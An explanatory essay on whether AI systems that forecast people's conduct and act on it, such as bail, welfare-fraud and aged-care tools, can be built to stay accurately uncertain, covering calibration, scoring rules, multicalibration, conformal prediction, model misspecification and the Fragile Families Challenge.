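# Whether a governing AI can be designed to stay uncertain about its predictions of people

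## What a governing AI is and what it can be uncertain about

A governing AI is an AI system that forecasts people's conduct or circumstances and has authority to act on the forecast, either alone or through officials. This excludes weather services, which don't govern anybody, and traffic lights, which don't forecast what drivers will do. The nearest established term is "predictive optimization", which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues coined in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to decide how to treat that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that fit, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. "Governing AI" also covers guesses about existing facts that nobody has established, such as whether a claimant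 lied on a form, and systems far more capable than any now in use.

Whether designers can make such a system stay uncertain about people depends partly on what "uncertain" means for a machine. In the sense that matters here, a machine is uncertain if the probabilities it computes are no more extreme than its evidence supports and its actions depend on those probabilities, whether or not it feels doubt.

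### From a risk score to a ruler

Real systems differ a good deal in how directly a forecast leads to a consequence. In weaker systems, an official reads a score and then makes the decision. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, estimates the chance that police will rearrest a defendant within two years or that the defendant will miss a court date, and a judge decides on release and bail. In child protection, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, named after a Pennsylvania county, estimates the chance of foster care or repeated referrals within two years, and county staff decide whether to investigate the family. American states that face federal penalties for errors in food-stamp payments are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications for likely mistakes before paying benefits, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

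An algorithm can make the decision even when a person carries out the assessment. In Australia, human assessors interview older people who want care at home, but what the Australian National Audit Office calls a "rules-based algorithm" assigns their funding levels, and the assessors cannot change the result. The eight levels run from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reported that no public evidence shows how well these levels predict the care people turn out to need. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has called for a law that lets assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. In the meantime, the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January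 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A set of hand-written rules is AI only in a loose sense, but this one ranks so high on the scale because of its authority over people.

In more automated systems, the computer's output takes effect by itself. Another Australian system cancelled job seekers' payments whenever its records showed a missed obligation. A 2022 law change had given officials discretion over each cancellation, but nobody added that step to the software, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reported. Legislators now disagree about how much decision-making to hand over to computers. New Zealand's parliament passed a bill in May 2026 that widens automated benefit decisions, but only where a decision is straightforward and needs no discretion, according to the New Zealand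 Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). An Australian disability-insurance bill of the same year would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

The most ambitious official plan comes from the United Arab Emirates. Under the plan, described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government has two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of actions without step-by-step instruction, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". This target includes little detail about which decisions about individuals the systems will make. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in *Beware of Government by AI*, call the plan reckless, partly because an AI agent's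 mistake can hurt thousands of people before anybody notices, while a caseworker's hurts one.

A system's title doesn't show where it falls on the scale. Albania announced an AI "minister" named Diella in 2025, but the decree made the prime minister responsible for it, and DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence that it decides anything. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a procedure in which a human procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage. Budget cuts may move agencies up the scale. An IT manager at the US Agriculture Department said keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*), though he was talking about IT work, not decisions about citizens.

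The most extreme case is a superintelligent ruler, an AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task and governs them. Nobody has built one. We can apply evidence about the software in a benefit office to such an AI only by argument, and the argument may fail at several points.

### What a forecast is and how it fails

A forecast is a probability assigned to something not yet known about a person or a population. It can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse.

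Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases a forecaster gives a 70% chance come true. Discrimination, which here has nothing to do with prejudice, is the ability to separate the cases that come true from those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. If 2% of claimants commit fraud, a tool that gives every claimant a 2% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to investigate. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, points out that a model may also rank patients perfectly and still give all of them probabilities that are too high.

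*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compared five models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. All five scored between 0.81 and 0.84 for discrimination, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so they looked equivalent on that measure. Yet one overestimated risk over part of the range, another underestimated it, and the same patient could get very different probabilities depending on which model the hospital used. Researchers often miss such errors because they don't check for them. The systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction, found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

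Overconfidence, which means stating probabilities closer to certainty than the results justify, is the form of miscalibration that matters most for a system with power over people. Law professor Cary Coglianese gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. Before two college football games on New Year's Day 2026 had started, Google's Gemini reported the winners as settled fact. It named Indiana, which won, and Georgia, which lost, but it had no better basis for the first answer than for the second. A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster's confidence was justified, so calibration has to be measured over many comparable cases. Coglianese points out that a government agency can validate a tool on a task that repeats, but can't check advice on where to set a national ozone limit by counting how often such advice was right, because it sets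 basically one such limit per pollutant. A governing AI that handles benefit claims can therefore be judged by its track record in a way that one making national policy cannot.

A well-calibrated 50% can reflect two different states of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. The uncertainty about the coin is irreducible ("aleatoric"), which means it remains however well the forecaster uses the available data. The uncertainty about the word is model uncertainty ("epistemic"), which comes from limited data or from not knowing which model is right.

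Many Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probability, say the difference may not matter to someone who has to decide now, since only the overall probability then counts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced choices but observe that many choices can wait. An agency can decline to decide, or it can gather more information, which is worthwhile only if there is something to learn.

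The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Two groups of people who overlap completely on one measurement may separate cleanly once somebody records a second, so uncertainty is only irreducible relative to the data available. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, adds that the classification depends on the definitions and the class of models a researcher picks. Some model uncertainty also remains no matter how much more data of the same kind one collects. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that removing it requires changing where the data come from. A benefit agency that investigates only the people its software flags is plausibly in this position. It could keep collecting flagged files indefinitely and still not know how much fraud there is among everyone else, which a modest random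 sample would show.

### Reading a flag as a verdict

Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and that 2,000 of them have committed fraud. The agency has a tool that flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones. (The figures are illustrative.) It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 and misses 400. It also flags 5% of the 98,000 honest claimants, which is 4,900 people. There are now 6,500 flags, of which 1,600 are correct:

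1,600 / 6,500 ≈ 0.246

So a flagged claimant has about a 25% chance of being fraudulent and about a 75% chance of being honest. The 5% is a different figure, the chance that an honest claimant gets a flag. A fraudulent claimant is sixteen times as likely as an honest one to get a flag (80% against 5%), but honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so on average the tool flags 49 honest claimants for every 16 fraudulent ones.

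The flag is still useful, because investigators would find 1,600 frauds in the 6,500 flagged files, compared with about 130 in the same number of files chosen at random.

Now suppose the agency treats everyone flagged as guilty and stops their payments. It cuts off 4,900 honest people to stop 1,600 dishonest ones, about three for each. It has treated a 25% chance of fraud as a certainty without learning anything new about any claimant. Its records will also show 6,500 frauds, a rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%, and the tool will appear never to have flagged an innocent person. Unless claimants appeal and win, nothing in the files will contradict this. Such errors also happen in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.

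The tool may have attached a correct probability of 25% to every flag. If so, the overconfidence came in when the agency, or whatever software sends the letters, discarded that number.

### Four things to be unsure of

The 25% measures uncertainty about what a person has done or will do. Most people mean this kind of uncertainty when they talk about predicting behaviour, but a governing AI also faces three other kinds.

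The system can also be uncertain about whether its own model is right. The 80%, 5% and 2% figures may not hold where the agency uses them. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions on pre-trial detention whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the thresholds were badly off and courts detained too many people. If the benefit example had a similar drop, from 2,000 frauds to 200, the tool would flag 160 guilty people and 4,990 honest ones. A flagged person would then have a 3% chance of being guilty, but the software would still report 25%.

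A governing AI can also be uncertain about what its intervention will cause. A judge who has a forecast that a defendant will reoffend still doesn't know how bail would affect that risk, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely. Similarly, the benefit office can estimate the probability that a claimant cheated without knowing what will happen to the household after the payment stops. That depends on rent, savings and children, and a fraud model may have no data on any of them.

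The last thing a governing AI can be uncertain about is what people want. Mistakes about this often start when developers choose what to measure. Optum's ImpactPro, a tool that picks patients for extra medical help, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. But people with poor access to care have lower costs than their illnesses would warrant, so ImpactPro could predict costs with perfect calibration and still pass over patients the programme is meant to help. State food-stamp offices may face a similar problem, because the federal government penalises them for payment errors and not for leaving eligible families without food.

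A design can thus do well on one of the four and badly on another, and it can fail in the opposite direction from ImpactPro. A machine could be designed to be so unsure of what people want that it consults them at every turn, yet still rely on the wrong fraud rate. It would ask the public what to do about fraudsters, but most of the people it flagged as fraudsters would be innocent. Praise for an AI's "humility" is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the AI is uncertain about.

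### Accurate doubt and restraint

The benefit example suggests splitting the main question into whether the system can stay accurately uncertain about all four matters, not only the easiest to score, and whether that uncertainty will restrain what it does. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, makes a similar distinction between whether a probability matches the observed frequency and whether acting on it does more good than harm. It treats the cut-off at which doctors operate as a further choice. An agency that correctly estimates a probability of 25%, but has a rule that stops payments at 20%, has solved only the first part of the problem. An official who has a crude flag and no probability, but phones the claimant and asks for a payslip, has made some progress on the second.

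There are four kinds of answer. The first is better calibration, in which developers test stated probabilities against results and correct them. The second is a cautious decision rule, which makes the system hold back from drastic action when its forecast could be wrong. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) is of this kind. The third is deference, in which the system leaves a decision to a person, or lets a person reverse it, when it could have acted alone. The off-switch game is a mathematical model of this idea. The fourth is to refuse such systems the authority in the first place. Wang and colleagues hold that any application of predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that the developer has to show how it avoids the known flaws.

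## How a forecaster's uncertainty is measured and corrected

Developers can't improve a system's calibration until they can measure it. Let y be 1 if the event in question happens to a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(x) be the probability that the system computes from that person's records, x. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, writes the condition for perfect calibration as

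Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v

for every probability v between 0 and 1, where the bar means "given that". A tool that gives every benefit claimant the same 2% chance of fraud can meet this condition, so forecasters also need a score that improves when they tell people apart.

### Scoring rules

The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, squares it, and averages the result over all N cases:

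Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both measure a forecast's error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

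Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really has. Suppose a forecaster's real probability is p and it states q. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), so it can only reduce (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses the same squared difference to show that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that every misstatement makes the expected score worse. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is lowest at q = p.

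Squaring the gap removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the score were the plain gap, a forecaster whose real estimate is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. With the squared gap, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reports that Brier mentioned, when he proposed his score, that forecasters could not game it.

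In a hypothetical population, 30% of people will miss a court date. Forecaster A gives everyone a 30% chance of missing it. Forecaster B gives a quarter of the people a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance, and the two groups do miss court at those rates. Forecaster C finds the same two groups but gives them chances of 100% and 0%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
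|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 90% for a quarter, 10% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| C | 100% for a quarter, 0% for the rest | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | infinite |

The two middle columns show the parts of a standard split of the Brier score, given in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021). The calibration part is the squared gap between each stated probability and how often the outcome occurred among the people given that probability, averaged over people. C is off by ten percentage points in both groups, so its calibration part is 0.1² = 0.01. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among people with the same forecast. A gives everyone the same forecast, so its refinement part is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In B and C, the figure for each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to every proper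 scoring rule.

So A and B are both perfectly calibrated, though A doesn't distinguish between individuals. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that the refinement part is also the lowest Brier score achievable by relabelling the forecaster's groups. Replacing two numbers would turn C into B, but no relabelling could turn A into B because A has only one group.

The Brier score barely penalises C's false certainty. C's score is only 0.01 worse than B's, while A's is 0.12 worse, so an agency that picks tools by Brier score alone would rank C well above A. But an official who sees a forecast of 100% has no reason to check it, and if C makes forecasts about 100,000 people, it will give 25,000 of them a 100% chance of the event and be wrong about 2,500. It will give the other 75,000 a 0% chance and be wrong about 7,500.

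The logarithmic score is infinitely bad for C as soon as one "impossible" event happens. Even if C changed its forecasts to 99.9% and 0.1%, it would score about 0.69, which is worse than A, who knows nothing about individuals. But *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that because the logarithmic score goes to infinity as the stated probability goes to zero, removing a single outlier can lead to very different conclusions. A clerk's typing error could therefore influence which model looks best more than thousands of ordinary files do. I don't think either score is right for every purpose, but an agency that acts on near-certainties has more reason to look at the logarithmic one.

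Scores from different populations aren't comparable. A forecaster that gives everyone the base rate q gets a Brier score of q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) observes. If 2% of claimants commit fraud, this score is about 0.02, which looks far better than B's 0.09 even though the forecaster uses no information about individual claimants.

### Recalibration on held-out data

C's mistake is easy to repair because only the labels are wrong. Developers usually recalibrate the model on held-out data, meaning past cases they kept out of training. They need these cases because a model partly memorises chance patterns in its training data, so it looks better calibrated on that data than it will be on new people.

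Suppose the developers have 1,000 held-out cases. They run the model on them and group the results by stated probability, which for C gives 250 people at 100% and 750 at 0%. They then find that the event occurred for 225 of the 250 and 75 of the 750. From then on, the software reports 90% wherever the model outputs 100%, and 10% wherever it outputs 0%. A model with many different outputs needs a fitted curve or more bins, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

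This guarantees that the corrected probabilities match the frequencies among new people from the same population, apart from sampling error. With 250 cases at 90%, that error is about four percentage points either way. The guarantee doesn't cover discrimination, and recalibrating A would still leave it predicting 30% for everyone.

Recalibration also depends on the population staying the same. Recalibrating the Public Safety Assessment on the old data would not have corrected its predictions where violent reoffending was much rarer than in those data. A change of policy can also make predictions inaccurate. If a court starts sending text reminders to everyone given a 90% chance of missing a court date, fewer of them will miss their dates, and the 90% estimate will be too high.

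Developers can repeat the procedure with newer cases, but they have to wait for outcomes. If a tool predicts rearrest within two years, they have complete outcomes only for forecasts made at least two years ago. If conditions changed a year ago, all of those forecasts were made before the change.

### Multicalibration across groups

Calibration is measured across everyone who gets the same forecast, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a hospital's software might give 200 patients a 30% risk of readmission, and 60 of them might return, as forecast. If those 60 include 40 of the 100 patients who live alone and 20 of the 100 who live with family, the software understated the risk for the first group and overstated it for the second.

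Multicalibration requires calibration inside every group on a list. In Perdomo's notation, the condition becomes

Pr(y = 1 | f(x) = v, x ∈ G) = v

for each group G. The groups can overlap, so the list might include women, people over 70, and women over 70. A basic algorithm looks for a combination of group and forecast where the observed frequency is too far from the stated probability. It shifts the forecasts for those people to close the gap, and then it searches again, because the shift may have upset another group. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least some minimum amount, so the process must eventually stop.

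The result is calibration, within a chosen tolerance, for every group on the list, provided that the data contain enough people from each group and that future members resemble past ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed for ordinary calibration with an error of at most ε grows like 1/ε². For multicalibration, it grows at about 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, and at 1/ε² if the number of groups doesn't grow. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many cases at the 1/ε² rate and eight times as many at the 1/ε³ rate.

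*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports that estimating a finished predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor from data. An outside auditor could therefore have a harder job than the vendor who built the tool.

Multicalibrated forecasts stay calibrated if the list divides people into separate groups and only the sizes of the groups change, because the forecasts were already calibrated within each group. They fail if behaviour changes within a group, such as when a factory closes and its former workers start to miss payments. They can also be wrong for any group that isn't on the list, and nobody can list a group that the records don't identify. If the hospital never records who lives alone, its software can't correct the error in the example.

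### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single probability with a set of answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For example, a tool might predict which of eight levels of care an older person will need. The developers run it on 999 held-out people whose needs they know and give each case a "strangeness" score, such as one minus the probability the tool gave to the true level. They then find the 900th smallest score. For a new person, the tool lists every level whose strangeness score would be no higher than that. The list might be "level 4" for a routine case and "levels 3 to 7" for a confusing one.

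If the new person comes from the same population as the other 999, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 900 places, and whenever it does, the list contains the true level. This guarantee holds regardless of how good the tool is, but a worse tool produces longer lists.

A 90% guarantee over the whole population doesn't mean 90% for each person. If a tenth of the applicants have unusual conditions, the lists could contain the right level for half of them and about 94% of everyone else, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Similarly, if 98% of claimants are honest, software that answers "honest" for everyone exceeds 90% coverage but misses every fraud.

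The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several extensions for when this assumption fails. Some give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, and another keeps adjusting a single parameter as outcomes arrive. The paper itself studies a lender whose credit policy changes how people behave. Its method starts at the safest threshold, where nobody gets a loan, and loosens it step by step, adding a safety margin at each step for how much borrowers might react. The lender has to choose a margin larger than the true reaction, whose size it usually doesn't know, so the guarantee depends on somebody's judgement about how borrowers behave.

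### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The software averages their probabilities and treats their disagreement as a sign of model uncertainty. Suppose five models each estimate a 25% chance that a claimant committed fraud. Their agreement suggests the remaining uncertainty lies in the case itself, given the available records. If the five instead estimate 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, the average is still 25%, but the models have learned different things from the same historical data. An official might then want more information before acting.

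Unlike conformal prediction, an ensemble has no general guarantee. Disagreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on the same data often make the same ones. If the agency's files contain no self-employed claimants, all five models may apply the pattern for salaried workers to them and agree closely on a wrong answer. The ensemble can therefore miss a population change when a warning would help. A policy change is a worse problem because every model was trained on data from the old policy. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is safe, though disagreement is still a decent reason to slow down.

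### How more data can produce false certainty

Collecting more data helps resolve a system's uncertainty if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. If none of those hypotheses is true, which is called misspecification, more data can make the system more certain of something false.

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a system with only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 50% or that it is 80%. It starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds after each toss by how much better one hypothesis predicted the result. A head is 1.6 times as likely under 80% as under 50%. A tail is 2.5 times as likely under 50% as under 80%. Five tosses with three heads and two tails therefore multiply the odds in favour of 50% by 2.5² / 1.6³, or about 1.526. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, this has happened twenty times over:

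1.526²⁰ ≈ 4,700

The system's odds are now about 4,700 to 1 in favour of the 50% hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, they are about 5 × 10³⁶ to 1, even though both hypotheses are false.

Bayes' rule correctly favors 50%, the less wrong of the two hypotheses, but being far better than the alternative doesn't make a hypothesis almost certainly true. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) describe the general pattern in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. Each hypothesis has a distance from the truth, a technical measure of how badly it predicts the data. Its probability shrinks exponentially with the number of observations multiplied by how much farther it is from the truth than the best available hypothesis. Jewson contrasts this misspecification with a badly chosen prior, the probabilities the system starts with. More data reduce the prior's influence but generally don't cure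 misspecification.

A benefit agency could run into the same problem. Suppose its model allows only two explanations for missed deadlines, forgetfulness and dishonesty, when the agency has been posting letters to old addresses. More missed deadlines may raise the probability of whichever explanation fits less badly, but they can't raise the probability of a wrong address, because the model doesn't include that possibility.

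When two hypotheses are equally wrong, luck determines which one a system comes to favor. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and a system that believes the chance of heads is either 40% or 60%. The data give no reason to prefer either hypothesis, yet after 1,000 tosses the system gives one of them a probability above 99% in about 73% of cases, and after a million tosses it does so in more than 99% of cases. When they change the 40% to 42%, making that hypothesis slightly less wrong than the other, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The 42% hypothesis wins in the long run, but after 1,000 tosses the system still gives the 60% hypothesis a probability above 99% in about 15% of cases.

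Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains why biologists so often get probabilities near 100% for evolutionary trees, including trees that contradict each other. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues found the same thing in economics in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020). A well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model had given one version a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. In 35% of these, one model got a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. A study of how the brain processes speech had published a probability of 1.00 that sound enters the network through one particular region, but some resampled data conclusively supported another region.

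They show mathematically, for linear regression, that three conditions make this more likely: the models differ widely in how they approximate reality, they are flexible in ways they don't share, and they underestimate how much the data vary. I expect models of human behaviour to meet all three fairly often. Gelman and Shalizi say social scientists generally agree that every model they use is false.

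### Remedies for false certainty

One proposal is to reserve some probability for explanations the forecaster hasn't considered. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five test positive, which favours "careless" by more than three million to one. But five positives out of five are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she starts to wonder whether the test strips are contaminated. Standard Bayesian updating gives her no way to add this hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn include a catch-all hypothesis from the start, and when somebody thinks of a new explanation, they split it off from the catch-all.

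The catch-all stops the inspector from concluding that the kitchen is almost certainly careless. But Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all no definite probability, so she still doesn't know how confident to be. The odds between "careful" and "careless" stay at three million to one, so a system that compares only its named hypotheses would behave exactly as before.

Suppose the catch-all for the coin does get numbers. It starts at 1% and treats every possible chance of heads as equally likely. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, it has risen only to about 1.8%, but after 600 in 1,000, it is more than 400,000 times as probable as the 50% hypothesis. More data now help because the catch-all makes predictions that the data can support. But while it is easy to describe everything else a coin might do, nobody can list every other reason a family might have missed an appointment, let alone say how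 likely each reason makes the evidence. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that adding "none of the above" is not a small technical fix, because even if someone could calculate how well it predicts the data, including it would generally change the results substantially.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Many hold that there is no rational basis for assigning a probability to a catch-all hypothesis. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this objection is unfounded and that orthodox Bayesians can model a new idea as the splitting of an old proposition. Even if de Canson is right, a designer still has to choose the probabilities. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will converge on the true hypothesis once someone has proposed it, and offers a version that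 keeps a form of the guarantee.

Tempered updating makes the system learn more slowly. It raises the likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gave to the data, to a power w below 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × likelihoodʷ

With w = 0.1, ten tosses count as one, so the odds after 100 tosses are 2.3 to 1 instead of 4,700 to 1. If the system averages its two hypotheses, weighted by those odds, it predicts a 59% chance of heads, which is almost right, but only by coincidence. After 1,000 tosses, the odds are back at 4,700 to 1 and the prediction is back at 50%. A fixed w only delays false certainty, and it can't produce the missing hypothesis.

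Tempering works better for ranges. A statistician who estimates an unknown quantity with a false model may report "95%" ranges that contain the best available value far less than 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the actual rate can be arbitrarily far from the stated one. Several methods choose w to make the ranges about the right width. Jewson points out that a single w can't in general do this for every quantity in a model, so an agency could get reliable ranges for average income but misleading ones for the effect of a sanction.

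Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check a fitted model by simulating new data from it and seeing whether the real data look similar. If the chance of heads were 50%, 100 tosses would produce 60 or more heads about 3% of the time, so that result would be suspicious but not conclusive. In 1,000 tosses, 600 heads would be more than six standard deviations above the expected 500. Those tosses would show that 50% is false, even though they fit 50% overwhelmingly better than 80%. Bayes' rule can't reveal this because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

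The check also works before anyone has a better model, and it can suggest where to look for one. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model from their own research on American voting, in which income had the same effect on votes in every state. The model didn't fit graphs of the survey data. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they had to expand it again.

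Checking a model takes judgement that is hard to build into the model itself. With enough data, any false model will fail some check, so somebody has to decide which failures matter for the decision. Passing a check means little if the check was unlikely to catch the error. For example, a fraud model could reproduce the national fraud rate perfectly while being wrong about every region. Software can run thousands of such comparisons, but a person has to choose which ones would reveal a harmful mistake. The agency using the model also needs outcomes to compare the predictions against, and it has none for claimants it never investigates.

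## How far individual people can be predicted

Recalibration can correct the probabilities a forecaster states, but it doesn't add any information about individuals. How useful a governing AI's forecasts can be therefore depends on how much anyone can know in advance about one person.

### Six outcomes at age 15

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a contest in 2017 called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children's parents and teachers, and later the children themselves, and had visited their homes when the children were three, five and nine. More than 750 journal articles had already drawn on the data.

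The contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six things at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for scoring. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The score was

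R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the released data. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For grades, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every child. Salganik and colleagues also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. The benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others.

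A calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.05 can make very few confident predictions. Suppose that 10% of families are evicted (an illustrative figure). A calibrated forecaster's R² is the variance of its forecasts divided by the variance of the outcomes, which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance of its forecasts is then 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, so a typical forecast is about seven percentage points away from 10%. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its average, implies that this forecaster can give at most 3% of families an eviction risk of 50% or more. A tool with the same R² that gave one family in ten a risk above 50% must therefore be overconfident.

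The largest errors were for the families an agency would most want to identify. Salganik and colleagues found that predictions of eviction, layoff and job training had large errors for families that experienced the event and small errors for the rest. Grades were hardest to predict for children whose marks were unusually high or low. The size of the errors depended much less on which method a team used. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes, so averaging the entries barely helped.

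The task was also easier than real forecasting, because contestants could learn from the age-15 outcomes of other families in the same study. But the contest covered six outcomes in one group of people, and Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time between them.

Weak predictions can still be better than an official's guess, which is a reason to compare a tool with the people it would replace. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing judges with a machine-learning model in bail decisions could cut pre-trial detention by 40% with no increase in crime (cited in Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*).

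### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and carried out 114 interviews to find out why the best model for grades, which had scored 0.19, made errors. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction, and some whose grades the model had predicted well. The researcher who led each interview didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

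They split the model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is everything in a child's record, Y is the child's grade average and f(X) is the prediction. The first part is irreducible error, how much grades vary among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for children with that record. If those children average 2.9 and the model predicts 2.5, the difference of 0.4 is learning error. If one of them gets 1.5, the difference of 1.4 from the group's average is irreducible, because nothing in the record distinguishes that child from the others.

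Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last measurement. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a stable and happy childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A smaller change affected Charles, who attended an online school. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but during the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

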